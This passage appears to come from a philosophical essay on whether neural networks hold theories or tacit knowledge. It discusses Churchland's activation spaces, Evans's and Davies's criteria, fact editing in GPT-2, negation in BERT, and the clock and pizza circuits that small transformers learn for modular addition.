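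This goes a little too far, because Laakso and Cottrell label every point with the input that produced it, so they compare a red sample in one network with the same red sample in the other. The labels connect the maps to the world, so the comparison isn't purely geometric. Fodor and Lepore have an answer to this too. If a pattern of activations means red because of its causal connection with red things, that connection seems to fix the meaning by itself, and it is unclear what the pattern's position on the map adds.

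They also doubt that similarity can replace sameness. A person comatose on their deathbed is in a state similar to death but is not dead. This matters in practice for theories, because two sonar networks could have a correlation of 0.93 and still disagree about an echo that matters to a ship. Matching distances also don't show that two networks reach their answers in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues examined a closely related method that neuroscientists use to compare brains with networks, and traced some of its contradictory findings to mistaken inferences about mechanism. The same caution applies when modern scientific networks have similar activations.

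### Whether every classifier has a theory

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples and gives each new case the label of the closest one. On the sonar data this method was right 82.7% of the time. It has no hidden units or trained weights, but it divides the space of possible echoes into mines and rocks, as the network does. If a useful division of a space is enough for a theory, then this list of stored echoes is also a theory.

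Churchland might accept something close to this. McCauley reports that Churchland counts any cognitive achievement as theoretical if the brain represents it in the same way as it represents science, and that he sets no precise standard for "the same way". Even the first processing step after the eye or ear counts, because weights shaped by earlier experience already transform the signal there. Churchland can still say that some theories are much better than others. For him, a good explanation activates a prototype that represents its subject in rich detail. He estimated that a typical human prototype carries information on at least a hundred million elements, whereas the sonar network's has 12.

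More elements would still not give the sonar network the breadth of a theory. It makes one kind of classification from one kind of evidence, and has no output unit for other objects, such as a shipwreck. It also fails Gopnik's requirement about counterfactuals, because it can't predict how the echo would change if the cylinder turned by twenty degrees. Its prototypes may not even help cause its outputs. The output depends on which side of the boundary a point falls and how far from it, so a point much farther from the boundary than the centre of the mine cluster can get a more confident "cylinder" classification than the centre itself.

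Perhaps the network has the concepts of a mine and a rock, even if it has no theory that connects them. For part of a network to represent a concept, Freiesleben requires that it respond to instances of the concept and that the network's predictions depend on it. This test is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, but without their condition about misrepresentation. Some researchers have claimed that single units represent such things as wheels or grass. Freiesleben finds the evidence weak, since these units often respond only loosely to those things and don't have the right effect on the output. This objection doesn't apply to Churchland's prototypes, which are patterns across a whole layer. But the predictions must depend on these patterns too, and measuring distances doesn't test whether they do.

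Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, suggests that networks have stand-ins for concepts, inner structures that give a network some of the abilities that concepts give people but fail in circumstances where a real concept would not. By Boge's standard, an animal with the concept of red needs a contrasting colour and at least two properties of another sort, such as round and square, that it can combine with either colour. The standard is modest enough for some animals to meet. Alex, a parrot studied by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, could report whether two unfamiliar objects were the same in colour or in shape. The sonar network doesn't meet the standard because it has only one contrast, between mines and rocks, and nothing to combine it with.

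Stand-ins can also correspond to features for which humans have no concept. Boge worries about a network that succeeds because it has picked up a real and general feature of this kind. This is the opposite of a common fault that researchers have named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' movements. A network with that fault relies on features of its data that do not hold elsewhere. The network Boge worries about would come closer to having a theory than the sonar network does, but nobody could restate what it had learned in sentences until somebody formed the missing concept.

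Brown thinks that Churchland's account applies to language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Their designs are new, but they still consist of layers of units joined by weights, and Brown considers the other differences mostly unimportant for philosophy. A network that learns from human writing should form maps of whatever structure the writing has, and if the writing contains knowledge about the world, the maps should contain some of it too. Brown argues that, if Churchland is right, the activation space is a model of the world. This is his answer to critics who say that language models know nothing because they have no such model.

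That answer is too simple, because the sonar network also has an activation space, and that space doesn't track where a mine is or what will happen to it next. We need experiments to find out whether a language model's activation space tracks anything similar. Brown also notes that any information a language model has about the world comes secondhand, through language, which Churchland considered a poor medium for representing things.

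## A hundred-sentence language and the facts stored in language models

Fluent speakers of English recognise at once that "Nancy likes Ben" and "Ben is liked by Nancy" mean the same thing, but few could state the grammatical rule that connects them. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that speakers nevertheless know the grammar of their language, in effect crediting them with an internalised theory of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares such a speaker to a cyclist rounding a corner. Equations correctly describe the cyclist's movements, but the cyclist doesn't need to know them. Rules of grammar could likewise describe how people speak without speakers knowing them, so anyone who thinks that speakers do know them has to give a reason.

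The philosopher W. V. Quine sharpened the problem with an imaginary case. Boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and boys at another learn it from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so both fit everything the boys say, but each guides only the boys who learned it. School records show which grammar each boy learned. There is no such record for a child who picks up English at home or a network trained on text, and their sentences alone cannot show which rules they use.

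### Ten names and ten predicates

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to choose between theories that fit a speaker's behaviour equally well. In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) describes Evans's example, a language whose 100 sentences each combine one of ten names with one of ten predicates. If the name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

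One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and a rule that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to whatever the name stands for. The second theory has compositional structure, so a sentence's parts and the way they are combined determine its meaning. Both theories give the same meanings for all 100 sentences, so no one could distinguish them through conversation.

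Evans suggested that the list and the compositional theory make different claims about what happens inside the speaker. If the list describes her, she has 100 separate states, each responsible for her understanding of one sentence. If the compositional theory describes her, she has 20, one for each word. Understanding a sentence involves two of these states, and each state contributes to her understanding of ten sentences.

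These claims lead to different predictions about learning. Suppose a speaker knows nine of the names and all ten predicates, and so understands 90 sentences. Somebody then points at John and says *Fa*. If she has a state for each word, she can now understand the other nine sentences containing *a* without having heard them. If she has only the list, she has learned one sentence and must still learn each of the other nine.

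The predictions about loss differ too. If a speaker with a state for each word forgets one name, she loses ten sentences at once. If she forgets a predicate as well, she loses 19, because one sentence contains both. A speaker with the list could lose any ten sentences. If an injury destroyed ten entries at random, the chance that they would all contain the same name would be about one in 1.7 trillion.

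The philosopher Martin Davies used another imaginary speaker to show that patterns of loss can still mislead. She stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a grid of memory cells with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Nutrients reach the cells along the rows and columns. If the supply to one row fails, she loses the ten sentences that share a name, although she only ever had a list of separate sentence meanings.

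Davies's solution was to look at revision as well. Suppose the speaker learns that *a* is really Harry's name. With a single state for *a*, she can correct ten sentences in one step, but with the grid she has to correct ten cells one by one, because the nutrients carry no information about who *a* is.

Revision can even distinguish between two compositional theories. One has 21 axioms, including a separate rule for combining names with predicates. The other has 20, because each predicate's axiom states how that predicate combines with a name. The title of a 1987 article by Davies asks whether "a 5% difference" can matter. It does if speakers ever have to change the rule, because one correction to a separate rule changes all 100 sentences, whereas without that rule they need a correction for each predicate.

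The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that revision closes the gap, which is that somebody might invent a mechanism that produces the right pattern of revision for reasons as irrelevant as nutrients. Wright objects instead that the evidence from learning and loss would fit the list just as well if we added that a single brain state contributes to the speaker's handling of every sentence containing *a*. That addition describes causes and makes no claim about meaning. Wright also points out that Evans requires only 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms, so nothing in the speaker corresponds to the rule of combination.

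These objections don't refute Evans's main point that patterns of learning, loss and revision can reveal how a system's inner causes are organised. In a neural network, researchers can damage or revise one part themselves, rather than wait for an injury, and see which answers change together.

Evans did not think that the state behind a word was a belief, because a belief can serve many purposes. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Susie believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She might refuse to eat it, keep her friends away from it, serve it to her enemies, or take a spoonful a day to build up immunity. The state behind *a* only helps a speaker to understand and produce sentences with *a* in them. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state isn't knowledge of any kind, because it has no connection with reasons or justification. That may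 be right about the word "knowledge", but a system could still have the organisation Evans described.

### Davies's middle grade

In 1990 Davies applied these ideas to neural networks. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025), Davies distinguished three grades of knowledge of a rule. The weakest, conformity, requires only that the system's behaviour fit the rule. The strongest is explicit representation, as in an old-fashioned expert system that answers a question by looking up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". Tacit knowledge lies between them. A system has it if its internal causes are organised as the rule describes, even though the rule is not written anywhere in the system.

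Budding illustrates Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge with a small network that receives sentences about landmarks and answers "Paris" or "Berlin".

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the names of cities clearly do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, one mechanism must be responsible for all of them. Every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, however worded, should reach "Paris" through the same part of the network. A network that had memorised each question separately would fail.
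- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that belong together must share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism, such as a unit that is active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up.

Davies thought typical networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If all the patterns share no common element, nothing guarantees that they will engage the same mechanism, and causal systematicity fails as well.

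Budding replies that an identical property isn't needed, because similar embeddings are enough to send related inputs along similar paths. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model first turns each word into, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. But similarity alone can't explain how a network keeps related inputs apart when they need different answers. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, so "Paris" and "Berlin" should be fairly close too, and a network that treated them alike would make mistakes about geography.

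Budding may concede more than she needs to. In the networks she discusses, a word-piece starts with the same embedding wherever it occurs, apart from an added code for its position. Context changes the activations only in later layers. So "coffee" enters the network as nearly the same pattern each time, much as Davies wanted. Budding does need the weaker condition for inputs that share a meaning but not a word, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built". In either case, a suitable input only makes it possible for a common mechanism to respond, and experiments are needed to find out whether one does.

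### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Like nearly all language models, it is a transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward step then transforms the activations for each word separately.

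To find out where the network retrieves a fact, Meng and colleagues ran it three times on prompts such as one about the location of the Space Needle, which is in Seattle. In the first run they recorded the network's normal activations. In the second they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" less likely. In the third they kept the noise but restored the recorded activations for one word in one layer, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

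Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activations for the last word of the name brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect seemed to come from feed-forward steps, which accounted for up to 6.6 points at that word, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers work as a memory. The input, called the key, is a pattern of activations that identifies the subject, and the output, called the value, is a pattern that carries the subject's properties. A grid of weights W turns the key k into the value v, so Wk = v. To change a fact, they found a value that would make the network give the new answer. They then calculated the change to W that would produce this value for the subject's key while altering the values for other keys as little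 as possible.

A memory with two weights shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The weights are 1 and −1, and a positive output means Paris while a negative output means Berlin. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0), which gives 1, and the Brandenburg Gate has the key (0, 1), which gives −1. Changing the first weight to −1 changes the answer for the Eiffel Tower to Berlin and doesn't affect the output for the Brandenburg Gate. But if the Louvre has the key (0.8, 0.6), its output drops from 0.2 to −1.4, so its answer also changes to Berlin. The method of Meng and colleagues would also change the second weight, to about −0.29. This reduces the total disturbance, but the output for the Louvre is −0.98, which still means Berlin. A real network has far more weights to keep the keys apart, but also far more facts to store.

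Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in nearly every case when the prompt kept its original wording, and in 96.4% of cases when it was paraphrased. For similar subjects whose correct answer was still the old one, the edited network gave that answer a higher probability than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary retraining on the false statement reduced this figure to 40.4%.

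Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. One change to the weights alters the answers to many wordings of a question and leaves most other answers unchanged, so the answers to those wordings apparently depend on a common mechanism. In her example, an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, and the network's walking directions to the tower then go past the Brandenburg Gate. The results come from GPT-2 XL and a somewhat larger network, GPT-J, both very small by the standards of 2026. Budding thinks it reasonable to expect the same of newer networks, but these experiments don't show it.

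### What an edit proves

Successfully writing a fact into a layer does not prove that the network stored it there before the edit. Budding reports that Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2023 and found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers that tracing had identified. Tracing was therefore a poor guide to where to edit a fact.

The mathematics of the method makes this less surprising. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a language model that isn't a transformer, starts from the observation that any linear transformation can be treated as a memory of keys and values. Networks are full of linear transformations, because their units compute weighted sums. If any of these transformations can take a new entry, a successful edit shows that the layer can influence the answer, but not that the original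 fact was stored there.

The tracing result has held up in at least one much simpler case. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) trained a toy network with two layers and found that the first layer's feed-forward step mattered more for recalling facts than the second's, in line with the earlier finding about early and middle layers. But this is more evidence from tracing, so it doesn't answer the objection that tracing and editing disagree. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, some of which do the same work. In that case, there may be a common mechanism that isn't located in any single place.

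A harder test is whether editing one fact also changes the facts it implies. "The Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark" implies "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle," but Meng and colleagues found that the network stores the two statements separately and that changing both takes two edits. A person who came to believe one would normally accept the other without being told.

Other consequences do appear, but they are hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues edited the network so that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. It then produced text in which Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit had evidently done more than swap one word for another, since the network filled in a medical career, but nothing in the edit implied that Curie invented a vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that edited networks generate plausible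 new claims that have no basis in evidence. The Brandenburg Gate might appear in directions to the Eiffel Tower because the network encodes in some general way that things in one city are near each other, or merely because "Berlin" makes "Brandenburg Gate" more likely.

Evans's language helps to show how much the editing results establish. A mechanism that handles ten wordings of the question of where the Eiffel Tower is corresponds to one entry in the list of 100 sentences, such as the axiom that *Fa* means that John is bald, except that it also recognises the entry in different words. The compositional theory would also require a single state for the Eiffel Tower that contributes to answers about its height, builder and location, and a single state for location that contributes to answers about every landmark.

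Meng and colleagues' results only hint at this. The key depends mainly on the subject, so different facts about the Eiffel Tower may well use the same key. Adding noise to the name can't confirm that they do, because it would also ruin the answers of a network that had memorised every sentence. The test on neighbouring subjects checks whether other things have kept their properties, not whether the edited subject has kept its other properties. The evidence supports tacit knowledge of particular facts more than tacit knowledge of a rule for combining them.

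### A rule about "not"

An earlier study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), examined how networks handle a better candidate for such a rule, which is that negation reverses the direction of entailment. One statement entails another if it guarantees that the other is true. For example, if someone is dancing, they are moving, so if they are not moving, they are not dancing. The rule works for any pair of words where one is more general than the other, whatever the words mean.

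Geiger and colleagues built 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "The three children are not holding plants" and the same sentence with "flowers". The network has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. "Not" comes before the changed word in 1,202 of the pairs. The researchers tested several networks, including BERT, an early language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text. They had trained BERT further on a standard collection of entailment problems.

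BERT was right on 94.4% of the pairs without negation and 2.2% of the pairs with it. Guessing would have given 50%, so the network almost always ignored the word "not". The standard collection did little to train it otherwise, since only 38 of its examples had negation in both sentences. Adding a second collection with about 18,000 such examples changed almost nothing, perhaps because few of them required the reversal.

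Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT on some of the pairs with negation, involving words such as "person", "instrument" and "tree", and tested it on pairs whose changed words had not appeared in that training, such as "dog" and "building". BERT now got 90% of the negated pairs right, which a table of memorised word pairs could not have done, and kept its performance on the standard problems. A copy without the original training on large amounts of text reached only 62.3%, so the later training seems to have built on what BERT had already learned about words.

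In Davies's terms, this result shows that BERT conforms to the rule on new words. To look for tacit knowledge, Geiger and colleagues wrote the rule as a short procedure: find which of the two changed words is more general, reverse the relation if the sentence contains "not", and give the result as the answer. If BERT works this way, some of its activations should represent the relation between the words before negation is applied. Probes recovered this relation from nearly all of the 36 places they tested. But the flask network also contained a copy of the volume that it didn't use, so the probes could not show that BERT used the relation.

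They therefore exchanged activations between examples. Suppose BERT is processing a negated sentence pair in which "elms" becomes "trees". The researchers replace the activations at one place in the network with those from a pair in which "dogs" becomes "pugs". If that place carries the relation between the words, the network should treat the change as general to specific, and its answer should flip. If the replacement comes from another specific-to-general pair, the answer should stay the same. This is close to Davies's test of revision, because it changes one piece of information and checks whether the rest of the process responds correctly.

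The researchers chose the most promising of the 36 places and made about seven million exchanges there, one for every combination of two examples. They then searched for groups of examples in which every exchange had the effect the procedure predicts. The largest group had 98 examples, and others had 63, 47 and 37. If the exchanges had affected the answers at random, a group of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely.

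The word "partially" in the paper's title is well chosen, since 98 examples are less than 4% of the set. The examples are also less varied than the rule requires, covering only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data. BERT may apply the procedure much more widely but in different places for different words, which a search at a single place would miss. It may also use one mechanism for a family of related words and something else for others. We can't tell which from the 90% score on new words, because it measures only BERT's answers.

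### Facts without a theory

Suppose future experiments found that each fact in a language model had its own mechanism, which worked for every wording of the fact and could be changed without affecting any other fact. By Davies's standard, the model would have tacit knowledge of each fact. The whole store would resemble a gazetteer, a list of places and their locations. A gazetteer can be accurate and enormous without containing a theory of geography, because no entry explains another or applies to an unlisted place.

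If one fact in a network could be changed without affecting any other, that would be evidence against the network encoding a theory. The claims of a theory are connected, so changing one should often require changing others. If the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, it is also in Germany and closer to Warsaw than to Madrid. A network that made these further changes after a single edit would be using general claims, such as that a building is in the same country as its city. Researchers looking for a theory in a language model should therefore study how facts are connected at least as closely as where they are stored.

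The rule about negation is comparable to a law. Unlike an isolated fact, it covers sentences that nobody has written yet, and it supports counterfactuals about what a sentence would entail if it contained "not". It becomes part of a theory only in combination with other claims, such as how "every", "few" and "without" affect entailment, and why only some of these words reverse its direction. Geiger and colleagues tested only "not". Even if BERT had learned the rules for all such words, it would have a theory of only one aspect of meaning. Some linguists now propose that language models are theories of human language, which would be a much larger achievement.

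## A network that learned modular addition

Geiger and colleagues could trace the rule about "not" in only a small share of their examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, traced a rule almost completely, from input to output, in a much smaller network that they had trained only to add modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 90 is 140, so the answer is 27. Clocks work the same way with 12 in place of 113, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

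### Memorising first

The network was a one-layer transformer. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign. Each number had its own arbitrary code, which carried no information about size or order, so at the start 50 was no more like 51 than like 7. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, going through this training set 40,000 times. They also used weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight slightly, so a weight stays large only if it helps reduce the error.

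The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right too. AI researchers call this kind of late jump grokking, after a science-fiction word for understanding something deeply. In these experiments it depended on weight decay or some similar restraint, and on a shortage of data. With enough training sums, the network improved on seen and unseen sums together.

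### From numbers to angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. A full turn returns to the starting point, so a total above 112 wraps around to the right place without a separate subtraction. The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency k. On each circle, adding 1 means turning by an angle w, which is k/113 of a full turn. On the simplest circle, with k = 1, w is about 3.19 degrees, and the method finds 50 + 90 in three steps.

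1. The embeddings turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. For 50 the angle is 159.3 degrees, which gives −0.9354 and 0.3536. For 90 it is 286.7 degrees, which gives 0.2878 and −0.9577.
2. The attention and feed-forward steps combine these four values using two trigonometric identities, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.0694 and 0.9976, the cosine and sine of 86.0 degrees, which is where 27 lies on the circle.
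3. The last weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). For c = 27, a + b − c is 113, a full turn, so the score is 1, the highest possible.

Using only one circle would be unreliable, because the wrong answer 28 scores 0.998 on this one. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each of which has the numbers in a different order. The number 28 is 44.6 degrees from 27 on the k = 14 circle, where the closest numbers to 27 are 19 and 35. Those two are mostly farther away on the other circles. If all five circles counted equally, 27 would score 5, 35 would score 1.40 and 28 would score −1.97.

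### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues intervened on the later steps because circles in the embeddings would show only that the network represents the numbers this way. Of the 512 units in the feed-forward step, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the error by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Keeping only the parts of the formula that represent the sum of the two angles reduced the error by 77%.

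They also changed the final scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Finally, they removed from the activations the ten patterns that carry the sines and cosines for the five circles, and the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The network is about as good a case of tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, as anyone has found, because it uses the same few circles for every sum.

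The researchers could then track the method's growth during training with two measures. The first is the network's error when its scores contain only the five frequencies, which falls as the circles become usable. The second is its error on the training sums when those frequencies are removed from its scores. Removing them barely raises the error of a network that has memorised the answers, but raises it sharply if the network relies on the circles.

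For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the circles, although its results on unseen sums barely changed. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had presumably been interfering with the circles on unseen sums, and the test error finally dropped. The network therefore moved gradually from memorised answers to a rule, even though its test results improved suddenly. The measures that track this change can be calculated only after working out how the finished network does its sums, and they don't predict when a sudden improvement will come.

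### Clock and pizza

Networks trained on modular addition do not all learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found at least two methods in networks that added modulo 59. Some networks used the clock, the paper's name for the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. Others used the pizza, which also places the numbers on circles but then takes the point halfway between the two numbers being added, inside the circle.

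On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the point halfway between 2 and 4. The point halfway between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three halfway points are on the same line through the centre. To find the sum, the network only has to find which line the halfway point is nearest to, like finding the right slice of a pizza. It must ignore which side of the centre the point is on, which is easy for units that replace negative numbers with zero. The clock method has to multiply sines and cosines, which is easier with attention.

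The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are different. The pizza's score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. On a scale where 1 means the score of the right answer doesn't depend on the gap between the numbers, a standard transformer got 0.85 and a version whose attention step treated all inputs alike got 0.17. On a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

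Using several circles makes up for the weakness, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The researchers could also move networks from one method to the other by adjusting how much the attention step varied with the input. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more of this variation before they used the clock method.

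Many networks used neither method. All of the one-layer networks had learned the task, but only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. Both findings may be right, since Zhong and colleagues' test required almost perfect circles, but the regularity may also partly reflect which networks researchers have chosen to analyse.

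### When two networks share a theory

Later work disputes the division between clock and pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks and also examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both the clock and pizza networks, the numbers entering the feed-forward units formed the same filled disc of halfway points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, "does not occur naturally in practice". The dispute is mainly about the middle of the calculation, since both groups agree that these networks begin with circles and end with scores that peak at the right answer. Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the scores could be correct even if clock and pizza networks share the same first steps.

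*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single description that covers both methods, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one number belongs to both sets. The circles do something similar but less exact. The circle with k = 14 favours 27 along with 19, 35 and other numbers close to it on that circle. Each of the other circles favours a different group, and 27 is the only number near the centre of every group.

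McCracken and colleagues distinguish this abstract algorithm from the ways of carrying it out. Two programs can search a road network in the same order even if they store their lists of places differently. A sufficiently vague description of the algorithm would fit any network that gets the sums right, including one with a memorised table. Theirs is more specific, because it implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. In networks of up to four layers, they could usually replace units with combinations of simple waves without reducing accuracy.

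How finely we should describe two networks before deciding whether they have the same theory depends on what we want to explain. If we want to predict mistakes, the difference between the clock and pizza methods matters, because a network that has lost all but one circle will fail on opposite numbers only if it uses the pizza method. The difference hardly matters if we want to explain why a network is right about sums it wasn't trained on. In both networks the numbers form a closed loop, and adding a given number moves every number round the loop by the same amount. These two shared features are the closest things to general claims that the networks contain. Two students who use different written methods of multiplication don't disagree about numbers, and it seems best to say the same of the clock and pizza networks. On this view, two networks can share a theory without having the same weights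 or taking the same steps, but giving the same answers isn't enough.

### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their methods look much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", to see which parts affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer were enough.

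Most of these units followed narrow rules. One activated for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within certain limits. An automatic test matched 91% of the important units to at least one such pattern. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", and other researchers have reported something similar in a network trained on the board game Othello.

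The researchers found no sign of grokking. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the heuristics built up gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic from the earliest copy that could do it well. The result depends on the researchers' categories, which they drew up from patterns that people could recognise. It also comes from models that read a number such as 226 as a single item, which makes it harder to use the digit-by-digit methods that children learn.

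*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported a structure much closer to the circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) says more than one research group has found that language models represent numbers with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. These periods suit decimal notation, whereas the periods in the small networks have no connection with how people write numbers.

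The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even totals implements a heuristic, but its response is also a wave with a period of 2. Several units that follow waves of period 10 with different starting points can together mark positions on a circle of ten numbers, which gives the last digit. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 units, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward step, that formed separate groups of this kind. Each group computed the sum for one period.

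The researchers had been studying questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama answered this one by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and might have been expected to move six places round it. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying activations from the August question into an ordinary sum made it answer 14 or 114. Across the months questions, this second test gave the predicted total, or the total plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The model also used the same few units for questions about weekdays and hours.

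This doesn't reduce all the heuristics to trigonometry. Units that pick out a range such as 150 to 180 don't obviously belong to a short wave. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and about 45% of the units important for each operation were important for that operation alone. Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the network also contribute. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a similar mixture that Anthropic researchers found in one of the company's older models, Claude 3.5. When the model added 36 and 59, one mechanism put the total at roughly 92 while others worked out the final digits, and together they gave 95.

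The unused circle of months is also a reason not to infer a network's method from its representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many language models have wave patterns in their number embeddings, but that models with similar patterns can differ fundamentally in how the patterns are organised for use. In networks trained only on addition, whether the waves appeared at all depended on how the researchers split numbers into pieces.

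### A principle, a theory or a skill

Beckmann and Queloz regard the small network's circuit as a case of principled understanding, which means grasping a principle that unifies many facts. They rank it above the two other kinds of understanding they distinguish in language models, having concepts and knowing facts. They look for two signs of principled understanding: getting new cases right, and replacing many memorised examples with one compact rule.

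The network clearly shows the first sign. The second is harder to judge because the network has more than 200,000 weights, far more than the 12,769 answers in the complete table. But the weights are organised compactly, since a formula with five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. That seems enough to distinguish the network from a table. Beckmann and Queloz also connect principled understanding with knowing why something is true, and the evidence for that is weaker. The network's method produces 27 as the answer to 50 + 90, but nothing in the network uses the method to explain that answer.

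They also argue that some kinds of understanding may not require simplicity. People need a few simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules in mind at once, whereas a language model can. This is a fair point about understanding, but it helps less in deciding whether a network has a theory, because a thousand separate rules would be no more connected than the entries in a gazetteer.

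The small network has some of the features of a theory. It received the numbers as arbitrary codes and learned to represent them as positions on circles. These circles appear nowhere in its data, so the network resembles a scientific theory that explains observations by something unobserved. The positions are related by a general rule that covers sums the network has never seen. But the network can use this rule only for addition. Subtraction is rotation in the other direction, so the circles contain what is needed for it, but the network has no way to receive a subtraction problem. It also couldn't add a number that was missing from all its training sums, because it would never have learned where to put that number on the circles.

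The evidence so far shows that the network adds using a method that follows a law of arithmetic. Researchers could test whether it has learned more than addition by adding a minus sign and continuing the training. If the network learned subtraction from a handful of examples and used the same circles, it would be reasonable to say it had learned something about the numbers and not just how to add them.

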